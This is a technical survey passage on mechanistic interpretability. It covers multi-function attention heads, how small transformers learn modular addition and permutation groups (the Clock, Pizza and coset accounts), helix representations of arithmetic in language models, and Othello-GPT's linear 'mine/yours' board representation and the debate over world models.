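Ablating the head at other tokens had little effect. The model therefore relies on all three behaviours, at least on prompts designed to show them. The researchers made no real progress on how the head produces these behaviours, so a single, more general rule in its weights could explain several of them. They suggested that the model uses one head for many purposes because this saves parameters.

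Many other heads also seem to have several functions. Kissane and colleagues used their sparse autoencoders to examine every head in GPT-2 small and found only 14 that might have a single role, which suggests that about 90% have at least two. This estimate depends on people judging whether the features linked to a head are related. They also tested head 10.2, a backup name mover in the IOI circuit, without the autoencoders. This head also copies digits and helps predict strings of encoded characters at the end of web addresses, and ablating it hurt performance on both tasks more than ablating any other head in its layer.

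Gould and colleagues found that their successor head in Pythia-1.4B also completes acronyms and copies earlier words. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) identified heads in EuroLLM, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3 models that help with several linguistic relations, some of them in different language pairs.

It is therefore safest to use a label such as "induction head" or "name mover" only for what a head does at one position in one kind of prompt, since the head may do something different elsewhere, even in the same prompt. As *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) points out, ablation alone shows that a head is important but not which function it serves. Janiak and the other researchers partly avoided this problem by ablating head 1.4 at one token at a time.

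They also warned that researchers often label heads based on their behaviour on a single narrow task, and named the work on copy suppression as an exception. McDougall and colleagues had tested their account of head 10.7 on ordinary web text, where a second function could have shown up.

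## How small transformers learn modular addition

A transformer that only adds two numbers modulo 113 has 12,769 possible inputs, so researchers can check an explanation of it on every one. Adding modulo 113 means keeping the remainder after dividing by 113, so 50 + 80 = 130 becomes 17. Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered such a model to explain *grokking*, which Alethea Power and colleagues had reported in 2022. A network that groks first memorizes its training examples but fails on all others. After a long stretch with no visible progress, it quickly learns to answer the others too.

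The model has one layer, with four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons. It takes "a b =" as input and gives its answer at the equals sign. Nanda and colleagues trained it on 30% of the possible pairs of a and b. It soon got all of these right, but took about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data) to reach nearly 100% accuracy on the rest.

### Adding angles

If the numbers from 0 to 112 are spaced evenly around a circle, adding two numbers means adding their angles, and a sum above 112 wraps around, as on a clock. The model uses several such circles. On the circle with frequency $k$, consecutive numbers are $k/113$ of a full turn apart, so the number $a$ sits at the angle $w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$.

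The algorithm has four steps:

1. The embedding converts $a$ and $b$ into $\cos(w_k a)$, $\sin(w_k a)$, $\cos(w_k b)$ and $\sin(w_k b)$ at a few frequencies.
2. The attention heads and the MLP combine these into the cosine and sine of the summed angle, $w_k(a+b)$. If $\theta_a$ stands for the angle of $a$ and $\theta_b$ for the angle of $b$, then

$$\cos(\theta_a + \theta_b) = \cos\theta_a \cos\theta_b - \sin\theta_a \sin\theta_b$$
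$$\sin(\theta_a + \theta_b) = \sin\theta_a \cos\theta_b + \cos\theta_a \sin\theta_b$$

3. For every possible answer $c$, the output weights rotate the result back by the angle of $c$:

$$\cos(w_k(a+b-c)) = \cos(w_k(a+b))\cos(w_k c) + \sin(w_k(a+b))\sin(w_k c)$$

4. The model adds up the frequencies, each with its own weight $\alpha_k$:

$$\text{logit}(c) \approx \sum_k \alpha_k \cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

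A cosine is largest when its angle is zero or a whole number of turns, so the right answer gets the highest possible score from every frequency. Step 3 is easy for a network because $\cos(w_k c)$ is a fixed number for each $c$ and can be stored as a weight. Step 2 is harder because it multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input.

For $a = 50$ and $b = 80$, the angles at frequency 14 are 70.1° and 328.1°. They add up to 398.2°, which is the same as 38.2°, the angle of 17.

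One frequency would be enough if the model could compute without error, but the margin would be tiny. At frequency 1, the answer 17 scores 1 and 18 scores 0.998, because neighbouring numbers are only about 3° apart. A higher frequency separates 17 from 18 but brings other numbers close to 17. The table shows the scores at the five frequencies the trained model uses, with equal weights for simplicity.

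| Answer $c$ | $k=14$ | $k=35$ | $k=41$ | $k=42$ | $k=52$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5.00 |
| 18 | 0.712 | −0.367 | −0.651 | −0.692 | −0.969 | −1.97 |
| 25 | 0.998 | −0.990 | 0.819 | 0.986 | −0.418 | 1.40 |
| 33 | 0.994 | 0.962 | 0.341 | 0.945 | −0.651 | 2.59 |

The waves all peak together only at 17. Frequency 14 alone gives 17 and 25 almost the same score, but frequency 35 puts them on opposite sides of its circle. With all the waves combined, the next-highest score is 2.59, shared by 33 and 1.

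### Evidence from the weights and from ablation

Nanda and colleagues looked for these waves with a Fourier transform, which rewrites any pattern over the numbers 0 to 112 as a sum of waves of different frequencies. Of the 56 possible frequencies, only six had a substantial presence in the embedding, and later parts of the model used five of those.

The matrix that maps MLP neurons to logits was almost entirely made up of ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. The remainder had less than 0.55% of the matrix's norm. Along each direction, the corresponding function, $\cos(w_k(a+b))$ or $\sin(w_k(a+b))$, explained 93% to 98% of the variance in the MLP's activations. The formula in step 4 explained 95% of the variance in the logits.

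The attention heads help with the multiplication. Each head splits its attention between $a$ and $b$, and the share on $a$ is close to 0.5 plus a wave in $a$ minus the same wave in $b$. The head multiplies this share by what it copies from each token, also made of waves, so its output contains the products used in step 2. But only two of the four heads work this way, at frequencies 35 and 52. The other two mostly amplify the embedding. For the remaining three frequencies, most of the multiplying must happen in the MLP, where 433 of the 512 neurons closely follow a simple formula in waves of a single frequency.

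The researchers then replaced or removed parts of the computation.

| Change to the trained model | Test loss |
|---|---|
| None | $2.4 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| Replace the 433 neurons with their formulas | $2.5 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| Keep only the ten directions in the MLP's output | $1.2 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| Keep only the five frequencies in the logits | $7.2 \times 10^{-8}$ |
| Remove the ten directions from the MLP's output | 5.27 |

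Guessing at random would give a loss of about 4.7, so the model is worse than chance without the ten directions. With only those directions, it does slightly better than it did intact. The IOI and docstring circuits, by contrast, performed somewhat worse than the full models when run alone.

### What happens before the model groks

Once they knew the five frequencies, Nanda and colleagues could track the mechanism separately from memorization throughout training, using two losses. *Restricted loss* is the loss when the logits keep only the five frequencies, so it falls as the general mechanism improves. *Excluded loss* is the loss on the training data with those frequencies removed. It stays low as long as memorized answers, which are spread over many frequencies, are enough to fit the training data.

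They found three phases:

- **Memorization, up to epoch 1,400.** Training loss and excluded loss fall together. The model does not yet use the five frequencies.
- **Circuit formation, epochs 1,400 to 9,400.** Training and test loss hardly change, but excluded loss rises and restricted loss begins to fall. The model is gradually replacing memorized answers with the general mechanism.
- **Cleanup, epochs 9,400 to 14,000.** The weights shrink sharply and test loss suddenly drops.

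So the jump in accuracy comes after the general mechanism has largely formed. Before the jump, the memorized answers interfere with the mechanism on new pairs. The researchers attribute the removal of the memorized answers to weight decay, a training rule that constantly pushes weights towards zero. Weight decay favours the general mechanism because it solves the task with smaller weights than memorization does.

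Other training runs support this account. The model never grokked without regularization. Weight decay and dropout both worked, but a penalty on the absolute size of the weights did not. Models trained on at least 60% of the pairs generalized immediately, while models trained on 10% or 20% had still not generalized after 40,000 epochs. Grokking therefore occurs in only some runs, when there is enough data to favour the general solution but not enough to keep the model from memorizing first.

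The two measures are less useful for forecasting because both use the frequencies of the finished model. Nanda and colleagues said they could not predict when the jump would come.

### Clock and Pizza

Four more models with the same design but different random starting weights also added angles. Each used three or four frequencies, which differed from model to model. Nanda and colleagues reported that every generalizing model they trained with weight decay used some version of the algorithm, including models with two layers or a different prime modulus.

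Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found in *The Clock and the Pizza* that a small change in design led one-layer transformers to learn a different algorithm for addition modulo 59. A standard model used the method above, which they named the *Clock*. In another model, they fixed the attention to treat both numbers equally. Its attention therefore could not multiply, and the model learned an algorithm they called the *Pizza*.

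The Pizza algorithm starts from the same circles but averages the two points:

$$\frac{E_a + E_b}{2} = \cos\left(\frac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right)\left(\cos\frac{w_k(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\frac{w_k(a+b)}{2}\right)$$

$E_a$ and $E_b$ are the positions of $a$ and $b$ on the circle. In the example of 50 and 80 at frequency 14, the average lies inside the circle at 19.1°, half the angle of 17. For other pairs with the same sum, the average may fall on the opposite side of the centre, so each answer has two opposite slices of the "pizza". The MLP ignores which side the point is on and doubles the angle, for which absolute values are enough, since $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ is close to $\cos 2t$. ReLU neurons, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through, can compute absolute values easily. The logits become

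$$\text{logit}(c) \approx \sum_k \alpha_k \left|\cos\left(\frac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right)\right| \cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

The extra factor makes the model less confident when $a$ and $b$ are nearly opposite each other on the circle. On an ordinary clock face, 1 and 7 average to the centre, and so do 2 and 8, although their sums differ. A Pizza model therefore needs several circles. Zhong and colleagues' Pizza model got 32.8% of pairs right with only one of its circles left and 91.4% with three, while the Clock model got 100% with three.

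The logits give fairly direct evidence that the Pizza and Clock algorithms are distinct. When the researchers isolated single circles in the model with fixed attention, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in its logits, and the Clock formula about 75%. They also compared the gradients of the logits with respect to each input. The two inputs play the same role in the Pizza algorithm, so their gradients should match. The average similarity between the gradients was 99% in the Pizza model and 33% in the Clock model.

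They then varied the strength of attention between fixed and fully learned. Models switched from Pizza to Clock fairly abruptly as attention grew stronger, and wider models switched at higher strengths. Some models probably use Pizza on some circles and Clock on others. Nanda and colleagues' main model may do this too, since attention forms the products for only two of its five frequencies.

Many models used neither algorithm in a clean form. In these experiments, only 34% of the one-layer transformers and 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers met Zhong and colleagues' strict standard for circular embeddings. In the others, the number embeddings lay along lines or more complicated curves, which the researchers left for later work. The well-explained models are therefore a minority of those that learned the task, at least across this range of designs.

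Zhong and colleagues ran the MLP on every input to check that it doubles the angle. As *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out, this confirms what the MLP computes but not how. The paper argues that the MLP performs numerical integration, with many neurons together approximating an integral.

### A dispute over permutations

Modular addition is an example of a *group*, a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them and a way to undo each. Another is $S_5$, the 120 ways to rearrange five objects, combined by doing one rearrangement after another. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) asked in *A Toy Model of Universality* whether networks learn to combine elements in the same way for every group.

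They proposed an algorithm that works for any finite group. Mathematicians can represent each element $g$ of a group by a matrix $\rho(g)$, chosen so that multiplying matrices matches combining elements. In this algorithm, a network looks up $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$, multiplies them to get $\rho(ab)$, and scores each answer by

$$\text{logit}(c) = \mathrm{tr}\left(\rho(ab)\,\rho(c^{-1})\right)$$

The trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and $c^{-1}$ is the inverse of $c$. When $c = ab$, the product of the matrices for $a$, $b$ and $c^{-1}$ is the identity matrix, which has the largest possible trace. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the trace is $2\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$, so the Clock algorithm is a special case of this method.

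In a network with one hidden layer trained on $S_5$, the group of rearrangements of five items, two representations explained almost all of the embeddings and 84.8% of the variance in the logits. One encodes only whether a rearrangement takes an even or odd number of swaps, and the other uses 4 × 4 matrices. In the neurons for the 4 × 4 representation, the part corresponding to $\rho(ab)$, the matrix for the product of inputs $a$ and $b$, made up only 11.3% of the variance, but removing it raised the loss from about $2 \times 10^{-6}$ to 7.55.

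Chughtai and colleagues repeated the analysis on seven groups, using two kinds of network. They concluded that the networks share a family of algorithms (*weak universality*) but not particular circuits (*strong universality*). Across 50 random seeds on $S_5$, the networks differed in which representations they learned and how many. A full description of one network may therefore not apply to another trained on the same data.

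Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the $S_5$ experiments and found no sign of matrix multiplication, apart from the even-or-odd case. They explained the neurons using *cosets*, equal-sized blocks that divide up a group. For example, sorting the 120 rearrangements of five objects by where they send object 1 gives five blocks of 24.

A typical neuron in their account receives one of five values from each input, depending on the input's block. The two values cancel exactly when the combined rearrangement sends a particular object to a particular place, such as object 1 to place 5, so if the neuron fires, that outcome is ruled out. Twenty-five such tests, one for each pairing of object and place, are enough to identify any rearrangement.

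"Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets" found that over 99% of neurons in 228 models on $S_5$ and $S_6$ responded to cosets to some degree. It also predicted that reversing the sign of one input's contribution would destroy performance, but that reversing both would do no harm because the values would still cancel. Accuracy was 0% in the first case and 100% in the second. The paper argued that the logits match Chughtai and colleagues' formula only because both depend on how many cosets $ab$ and $c$ share.

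Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both teams had described the neurons correctly but had not explained how they work together. Each neuron both follows a single representation and is constant on cosets. Any such function must come from a small set of vectors that the representation's matrices only permute. In the four-dimensional representation of $S_5$, for example, this set can be five evenly spaced vectors. A complete circuit for that set has 25 neurons, one for every pair of vectors, and its output depends only on how $c$ compares with $ab$.

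This also explains why networks learn one of $S_5$'s two similar four-dimensional representations far more often than the other, a puzzle Chughtai and colleagues raised. The smallest set of vectors for the rarer representation has ten members, so a complete circuit for it needs 100 neurons.

To test the explanations, Wu and colleagues turned each one into a program that computes a guaranteed minimum accuracy from a network's weights. If an explanation is good, its program should run faster than trying every input and give a minimum close to the true accuracy. The program for their own explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of 100 networks, in about a third of the time it takes to try every input. The program for the coset explanation gave no guarantee for any of the networks, which the researchers acknowledged could be partly due to how they had translated the explanation into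 a program.

Wu and colleagues also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a model for which the coset explanation could not be true, and got results in the same direction. This check is more worrying for circuit research in general, because it shows that an explanation can pass a series of causal tests and still be wrong about how the parts fit together. Wu and colleagues' own explanation fits only about half the networks.

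### One template behind several algorithms

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that Clock and Pizza models are two versions of one algorithm. They compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem, which shows how a few small remainders can identify a larger number. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13.

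Modulo 66, a wave of frequency 11 repeats every six numbers, so the response of a neuron that follows it depends only on a number's remainder after division by 6. Numbers that share a remainder form a coset. Modulo 67, which is prime, the same wave repeats only approximately every six numbers, and the neuron responds to a group of nearly equivalent numbers, which McCracken and colleagues call an *approximate coset*. Each frequency narrows the answer to one such group, and a few frequencies together narrow it to a single number.

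The number of frequencies needed to separate the correct answer from the others by a comfortable margin provably grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and Clock models, Pizza models and plain MLPs all showed this growth. In all three, first-layer neurons had the form of a wave in $a$ plus a wave in $b$. Networks adding modulo 66 also tended to use frequencies that give exact cosets, as the comparison with the Chinese remainder theorem would suggest.

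*On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) proposes the related hypothesis that Clock and Pizza models compute the same map through different intermediate steps. A pair of numbers, each placed on its own circle, corresponds to a point on a torus (the surface of a ring), and modular addition maps the torus to a single circle.

Whether this makes them one algorithm depends on how detailed the description should be. The shared template explains why networks of different designs use a few waves. But it leaves out the extra factor in the Pizza logits, which you would need to predict which pairs are difficult for a model. McCracken and colleagues also could not explain why networks with a single hidden layer and no trained embedding use every available frequency, while adding an embedding or another layer cuts the number to a few.

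### Why training finds waves

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) analyses two-layer networks to explain why training finds a solution built from waves. Each neuron begins with a random mixture of frequencies, and one comes to dominate. Which one depends on how strong each frequency was at the start and how well its phases were aligned across the weights. This would explain why models with different random seeds settle on different frequencies. Weight decay later prunes the other frequencies, which produces grokking.

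*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) argues that earlier theory assumes what it should explain by describing the weights in terms of waves from the start. The paper instead starts from the training data, works out which terms dominate the gradient, and uses them to derive how the network selects particular frequencies. Both analyses concern two-layer networks without attention, so they apply more directly to Pizza-like models than to the transformer Nanda and colleagues studied.

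*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) reports that networks learn modular multiplication by the same method as modular addition. Every nonzero number modulo a prime is a power of one fixed number, and multiplying two powers adds their exponents. Modulo 7, for instance, 2 is $3^2$ and 4 is $3^4$, so their product is $3^6$, which is 1. When the numbers are ordered by exponent, the network uses only a few frequencies and adds on a circle. Researchers had thought the method was different and messier because every frequency seemed to be involved, but according to the paper, this was a result of ordering the numbers by size. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found grokking and the same trigonometric identities in an image-generating model that adds numbers shown as pictures.

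### Addition in pretrained language models

Each of these networks was trained on a single operation. A language model learns arithmetic from ordinary text, and most of that arithmetic has no modulus, so representing numbers as points on a circle would help it less.

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), Kantamneni and Tegmark argue that language models use a form of the Clock algorithm. They found that three models represent numbers as a helix, which combines circles with a straight line and so encodes both repeating patterns and overall size. In one of the models, MLPs 14 to 18 turn the helices for $a$ and $b$ into a helix for $a+b$. MLPs 19 to 27 and a few attention heads then use it to produce the answer. At some layers, a nine-parameter helix for $a+b$ described the last token's activations better than a general-purpose 27-dimensional fit, and patching it in affected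 the model's answers.

Nikankin and colleagues had instead concluded in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", in which many neurons each recognize a simple pattern and promote the answers that fit it. One neuron in layer 30, for example, promotes both results with a certain pattern of digits and results in a certain range. The token it promotes most is "5", followed by "005" and "05". No single neuron computes the sum, but enough of them together can single out the right answer.

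The wave and rule accounts may be compatible. A neuron whose activation follows a wave with a period of ten will appear to implement a rule about the last digit, and one that follows a much longer wave will appear to implement a rule about a range. The features in GPT-2 small's greater-than circuit that each cover a range of years would fit either account.

Researchers still disagree about how the model gets from $a$ and $b$ to $a+b$. Kantamneni and Tegmark treat the helix for $a+b$ as compelling evidence of the Clock algorithm, since producing it is the algorithm's central step. But a Pizza model also produces the cosine and sine of the summed angle, and a large enough set of heuristics might too. The helix is therefore good evidence of how these models represent the sum, but weaker evidence that they calculate it by multiplying sines and cosines.

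## How a transformer trained on Othello moves represents the board

The other toy case, besides modular addition, is a transformer now known as Othello-GPT, which *Emergent World Representations* trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Which moves are legal depends on where the black and white discs are, and the lists do not include those positions. The paper found a representation of the board in the model's activations, and when this representation was edited, the model's moves changed to match.

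### The game and the model

Two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. Two discs of each colour fill the centre at the start, and black moves first. A new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of the same colour. The trapped discs then change colour, so a disc can change colour many times in one game.

Othello-GPT has eight layers with eight attention heads each, and a residual stream of 512 numbers. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square a player can fill. All its weights started random, so it had no built-in information about which squares were neighbours. The researchers trained one version on championship games drawn from a collection of about 140,000, and another on 20 million synthetic games made of random legal moves.

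The synthetic version's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time. The championship version's error rate was 5.17%, and an untrained network's was 93.29%. To rule out memorization, the researchers trained another version on games that never began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves. This excluded a quarter of all possible games, but the error rate on games the model had not seen was still only 0.02%.

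### Reading the board with probes

The researchers then trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white from the residual stream at the latest move. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activations, while a non-linear probe has a hidden layer that lets it combine them in more complicated ways. A probe that always answered "empty" would be wrong about 47% of the time.

| Network | Lowest error rate, linear probe | Lowest error rate, non-linear probe |
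|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on synthetic games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

The untrained network is an important control because a non-linear probe is itself a small neural network and might work out the board from traces of the moves, even if the model doesn't represent it. But on the untrained network the non-linear probe did barely better than the linear probe, so training must have put most of the information in the model. The researchers concluded that the model represents the board, though not in a simple linear form.

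### Editing the board inside the model

A probe can show that information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it. The researchers therefore chose one square, such as a white disc on E6, and changed the activations until the probe read it as black:

$$x' \leftarrow x - \alpha\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(p(x), B')}{\partial x}$$

$x$ is the residual stream at the latest move, $p$ is the probe, $B'$ is the altered board, $\mathcal{L}$ is the probe's loss and $\alpha$ is the step size. The researchers repeated the edit in every layer from the middle of the network onwards, because later layers also read unedited information. In one example, the layer just after the first edit restored the disc's original colour.

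If the edit works, the model should predict the moves that are legal on the altered board. The researchers compared the $N$ legal moves with the model's top $N$ predictions, and counted both the illegal moves included and the legal moves left out. The model averaged 0.12 errors per position over 1,000 positions, compared with 2.68 without the edit. It averaged 0.06 over 1,000 other positions, which no legal game could reach, compared with 2.59 without the edit.

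The unreachable positions are the stronger evidence, because no training game could have taught the model which moves to make in them. An optimized edit can mislead by activating a pathway the model does not normally use, as Makelov and colleagues showed in GPT-2 small. But the researchers optimized this edit to change the probe's output, not the model's moves, so the change in the moves tests whether the model uses its board representation.

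They also used these edits to see which squares mattered for a prediction. In the model trained on synthetic games, the squares that mattered were almost exactly those that made the predicted move legal. Many other squares mattered too in the model trained on championship games, which makes sense because it learned from the moves of strong players.

Probing alone cannot show that a model uses the board state it encodes. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained Othello models of several sizes. Even one with a single layer and a single head predicted legal moves about 95% of the time. Probes read the board from one-layer models about as well as from the first layer of larger ones. But editing the encoded board in the one-layer models did not change their moves to match, so they apparently do not use it. The same kind of edit worked in a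 model with four layers and one head.

### Mine, yours and empty

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* that the representation was linear, and that earlier linear probes had failed because they labeled discs as black or white. Othello-GPT predicts moves for black and white in turn, and it represents a disc as "mine" if it belongs to the player about to move and as "yours" if it belongs to the opponent.

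For example, suppose black opens at C5, which turns the disc on D5 black. White then replies at E6, which turns E5 white but leaves D5 black.

| Moves so far | Player about to move | Disc on D5 | Label relative to that player |
|---|---|---|---|
| C5 | White | Black | Yours |
| C5, E6 | Black | Black | Mine |

A black disc stays black, but the model's representation of it switches between "mine" and "yours" each time the turn changes. Let $m$ be 1 if the disc is "mine" and −1 if it is "yours", and let $t$ be 1 on black's turn and −1 on white's. The disc is black when $m$ and $t$ are equal and white when they differ. A linear probe for colour needs a sum, $am + bt + c$, that is positive for black and negative for white. The two black cases require $a + b + c > 0$ and $-a - b + c > 0$, and adding these shows that $c$ must be positive. The two white cases require $a - b + c < 0$ and $-a + b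 + c < 0$, so $c$ must also be negative. No linear probe can satisfy both conditions, but a non-linear one can combine $m$ and $t$ to recover the colour.

With the black and white labels, a linear probe can still recognize empty squares. If it identified all of them and guessed the colour of every disc, it would be correct about 76% of the time. Nanda and colleagues measured at most 75%. With the new labels, a linear probe reached 99.6%, slightly better than the non-linear probe's 98.7% with the old ones. Hazineh and colleagues found nearly the same improvement, from about 75% to 99.5%, in a model they trained themselves.

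In hindsight the new labels make sense, because the rules are the same for both players and a model that represents discs as "mine" and "yours" can use the same calculation on every turn. Consistent with this, many attention heads attend only to every other move, and therefore only to one player's moves. In Hazineh and colleagues' eight-layer model, nearly all the heads in the third and fourth layers did this.

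A linear representation is also easier to edit. For each square, the probe provides one direction for "mine", one for "yours" and one for "empty". To change a square's state, Nanda and colleagues added the direction for the new state to the residual stream at each layer.

| Change to the board | Errors with no edit | Errors after gradient edit | Errors after vector addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change a disc's owner | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
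| Remove a disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

Another direction represents whether the latest move flipped the disc on a square. A probe for this scored about 97 out of 100 on F1, a measure that penalizes both missed flips and false alarms. Subtracting the "flipped" direction for a disc that had just changed colour tended to make the model predict moves as if the flip had not happened. The average error was 0.486, compared with 1.686 without the edit. The effect is clear, but weaker than that of editing the disc's owner directly.

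The model does not seem to keep a second linear copy of the board. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, removed the probe's directions from the activations after layer 5 and trained a new probe on what remained. The new probe's accuracy was 33%, no better than chance, compared with 99.4% before the removal.

### A representation, not a full circuit

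These results all concern how Othello-GPT represents the board. The researchers did not trace which heads and MLPs compute the board from the list of moves, or which ones use it to predict the next move, so the results are not a full circuit like the one for indirect objects.

Nanda and colleagues did explain one part, the detection of empty squares. A square stops being empty when someone plays there and never becomes empty again, so checking whether that move appears in the list of moves is enough. Heads in the first layer copy this information to later positions. The vector they write for each move points almost opposite to the probe's "empty" direction for that square, with an average cosine similarity of −0.862, where −1 would be exactly opposite. A probe that separated empty from filled squares was 76.8% accurate before the first layer's attention and 98.9% just after it.

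Working out who owns a disc is much harder. Othello-GPT can't do it by replaying the game and flipping discs after each move, because that would take about one layer per move, and the model has eight layers for up to 60 moves. This makes the "flipped" directions puzzling, since they encode the change from one board to the next, but the model cannot simply apply those changes in order.

The board representation also explains only part of how the model chooses moves. From about the middle of the game, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the correct board. This still happened when they required only 90% of the board to be correct, or only the squares that made the moves legal. Simpler rules could work well late in the game, when most empty squares may be legal moves, but editing the model's representation of the board in the second half of the game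 still reduced the average error from 1.988 to 0.112. The model therefore seems to use the board alongside some other method, and the researchers suggested that it contains several circuits for the same task.

Editing the board representation at a single layer helps show where the model uses it. Hazineh and colleagues found that these edits worked best in the middle layers and early in the game. Edits in the last two layers had no effect, although probes there were still close to their highest accuracy. The model has probably finished using the board by then, even though the information is still in the residual stream.

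### Rules in single neurons

In 2024, researchers looking at individual neurons proposed that Othello-GPT works out the board with a "bag of heuristics", a phrase Nikankin and colleagues also used for arithmetic in language models. Each heuristic covers a small part of the board and is usually right. Singh and colleagues describe one in neuron 421 of layer 1. If the opponent has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the neuron pushes B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours". This is sometimes wrong, because A4 may have flipped discs along a different line without flipping B4. Other heuristics would then have to correct the mistake.

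A bag of heuristics and an algorithm may not be alternatives here. A model with eight layers has to do most of this work in parallel, and almost any parallel method would look like many local checks. If the same few rules recur in different parts of the board, it would be fair to call the whole set an algorithm, but evidence from single neurons cannot settle this.

Singh and colleagues looked for such rules automatically. For each MLP neuron, they trained a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions, to predict the neuron's activation. The questions could be about the state of any square, the latest move or the discs it flipped. With no more than four questions in a row, the trees explained over 70% of the variance in 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5. When they replaced well-explained neurons with their trees, the model still predicted legal moves accurately. Accuracy dropped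 sharply when they replaced the neurons with their average activations instead, especially in layers 5 and 6.

A more specific test relied on the same move being legal for different reasons. A disc on H3, for example, might trap others along a diagonal or along a row. The researchers zero-ablated the neurons that, according to their decision trees, responded to one of these patterns. Across the 48 squares outside the centre, the move's probability fell by 0.062 when that pattern made it legal and by 0.031 when a different pattern did. It fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of cases with the matching pattern and 0.76% of cases with a different one. This tenfold difference shows that the neurons are fairly specific, but the model still gave the move a substantial probability in most cases, so other components must help to detect the same pattern.

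The trees also start from the finished board, so they help explain how the model gets from the board to legal moves in layers 5 and 6, but explain much less about how the earlier layers build the board. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not cover mechanisms that carry flips forward from one move to later ones.

More recent work has returned to the representation itself. The linear probe has 192 directions, one for each combination of 64 squares and three labels, and treats them all as unrelated. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, trained a probe that gives each square a vector $r_s$ and each label a vector $f_c$. It scores a combination of the two by

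$$\ell_{s,c} = r_s^{\top} B\, f_c$$

The matrix $B$ is a linear function of the model's activations and represents the current position. The vectors for the squares and labels are the same in every position. This probe reached 99% accuracy with 56,582 parameters, compared with 98,304 for the linear probe. Using a standard method to compress the linear probe to about the same size lowered its accuracy to 85%, so keeping the accuracy high with fewer parameters depends on separating squares from labels.

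The square vectors also reflect the layout of the board. About 60% of the vectors nearest to each square's vector belonged to its neighbours on the board, a much higher share than in two control probes. Editing the model through this probe changed its moves almost without error. Lee and colleagues show that the directions can be described using separate squares and labels, but they do not claim that Othello-GPT stores the two separately, and they leave open how this description relates to the model's computation.

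### The dispute over "world models"

*Emergent World Representations* uses "world model" to mean an understandable internal model of the process that produced the training sequences. Othello-GPT's board representation meets much of this definition, since it tracks the game and affects the model's moves. Other researchers have asked whether the finding extends to other models, and whether an accurate board representation in the activations is enough to call it a world model.

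In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) argued for the term "world model" using seven language models: GPT-2, Bart, T5, Flan-T5, LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. They trained each model on Othello games, both from scratch and from weights pretrained on language. After training on the full synthetic dataset, every model predicted an illegal next move less than 0.1% of the time. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, error rates ranged from 2.8% to 6.2%. Pretraining on language did not generally help, and often made the models worse.

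Yuan and Søgaard were concerned that trained probes might pick up spurious correlations, so they compared the models with one another instead. They adapted a method for matching words between languages without a dictionary, and used it to learn a linear map from one model's representations to another's without labels for which positions corresponded. After this mapping, the average cosine similarity between pairs of models ranged from 72.6% to 97.2%. Yuan and Søgaard considered this stronger evidence for a world model than the earlier probing results.

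The similarity suggests that different architectures learn some of the same information, but it does not show that they all represent the board. Models that read the same games could share information about the latest move or how far the game has progressed. The comparison also used models trained on only 20,000 games. On synthetic games, models with that much training still predicted illegal moves roughly a quarter to over a third of the time, so they can hardly have represented the board accurately and used it well. The editing experiments give more direct evidence of a board representation, though they cover fewer kinds of model.

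Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, argued that predicting legal next moves is a weak test of whether a model represents the board. They imagined a version of Connect-4 with seven columns and 1,000 rows, in which players keep dropping discs until the board is full. A model that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal move in over 99% of positions because columns are rarely full.

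"Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model" proposed two stricter tests based on longer continuations. If two different games lead to the same board, a model should allow the same continuations after both. If they lead to different boards and a continuation is legal on only one of them, the model should allow it only there. For this second test, precision is the share of the model's distinctions that are correct, and recall is the share of the true distinctions it makes. The paper applied the tests to both versions of Othello-GPT, and also replaced some of the model's moves with other legal moves to see whether it could still finish the game.

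| Version of Othello-GPT | Same board | Different boards, precision | Different boards, recall | Fully legal games when 10% of moves are replaced at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Championship | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 | 5% |
| Synthetic | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 97% |

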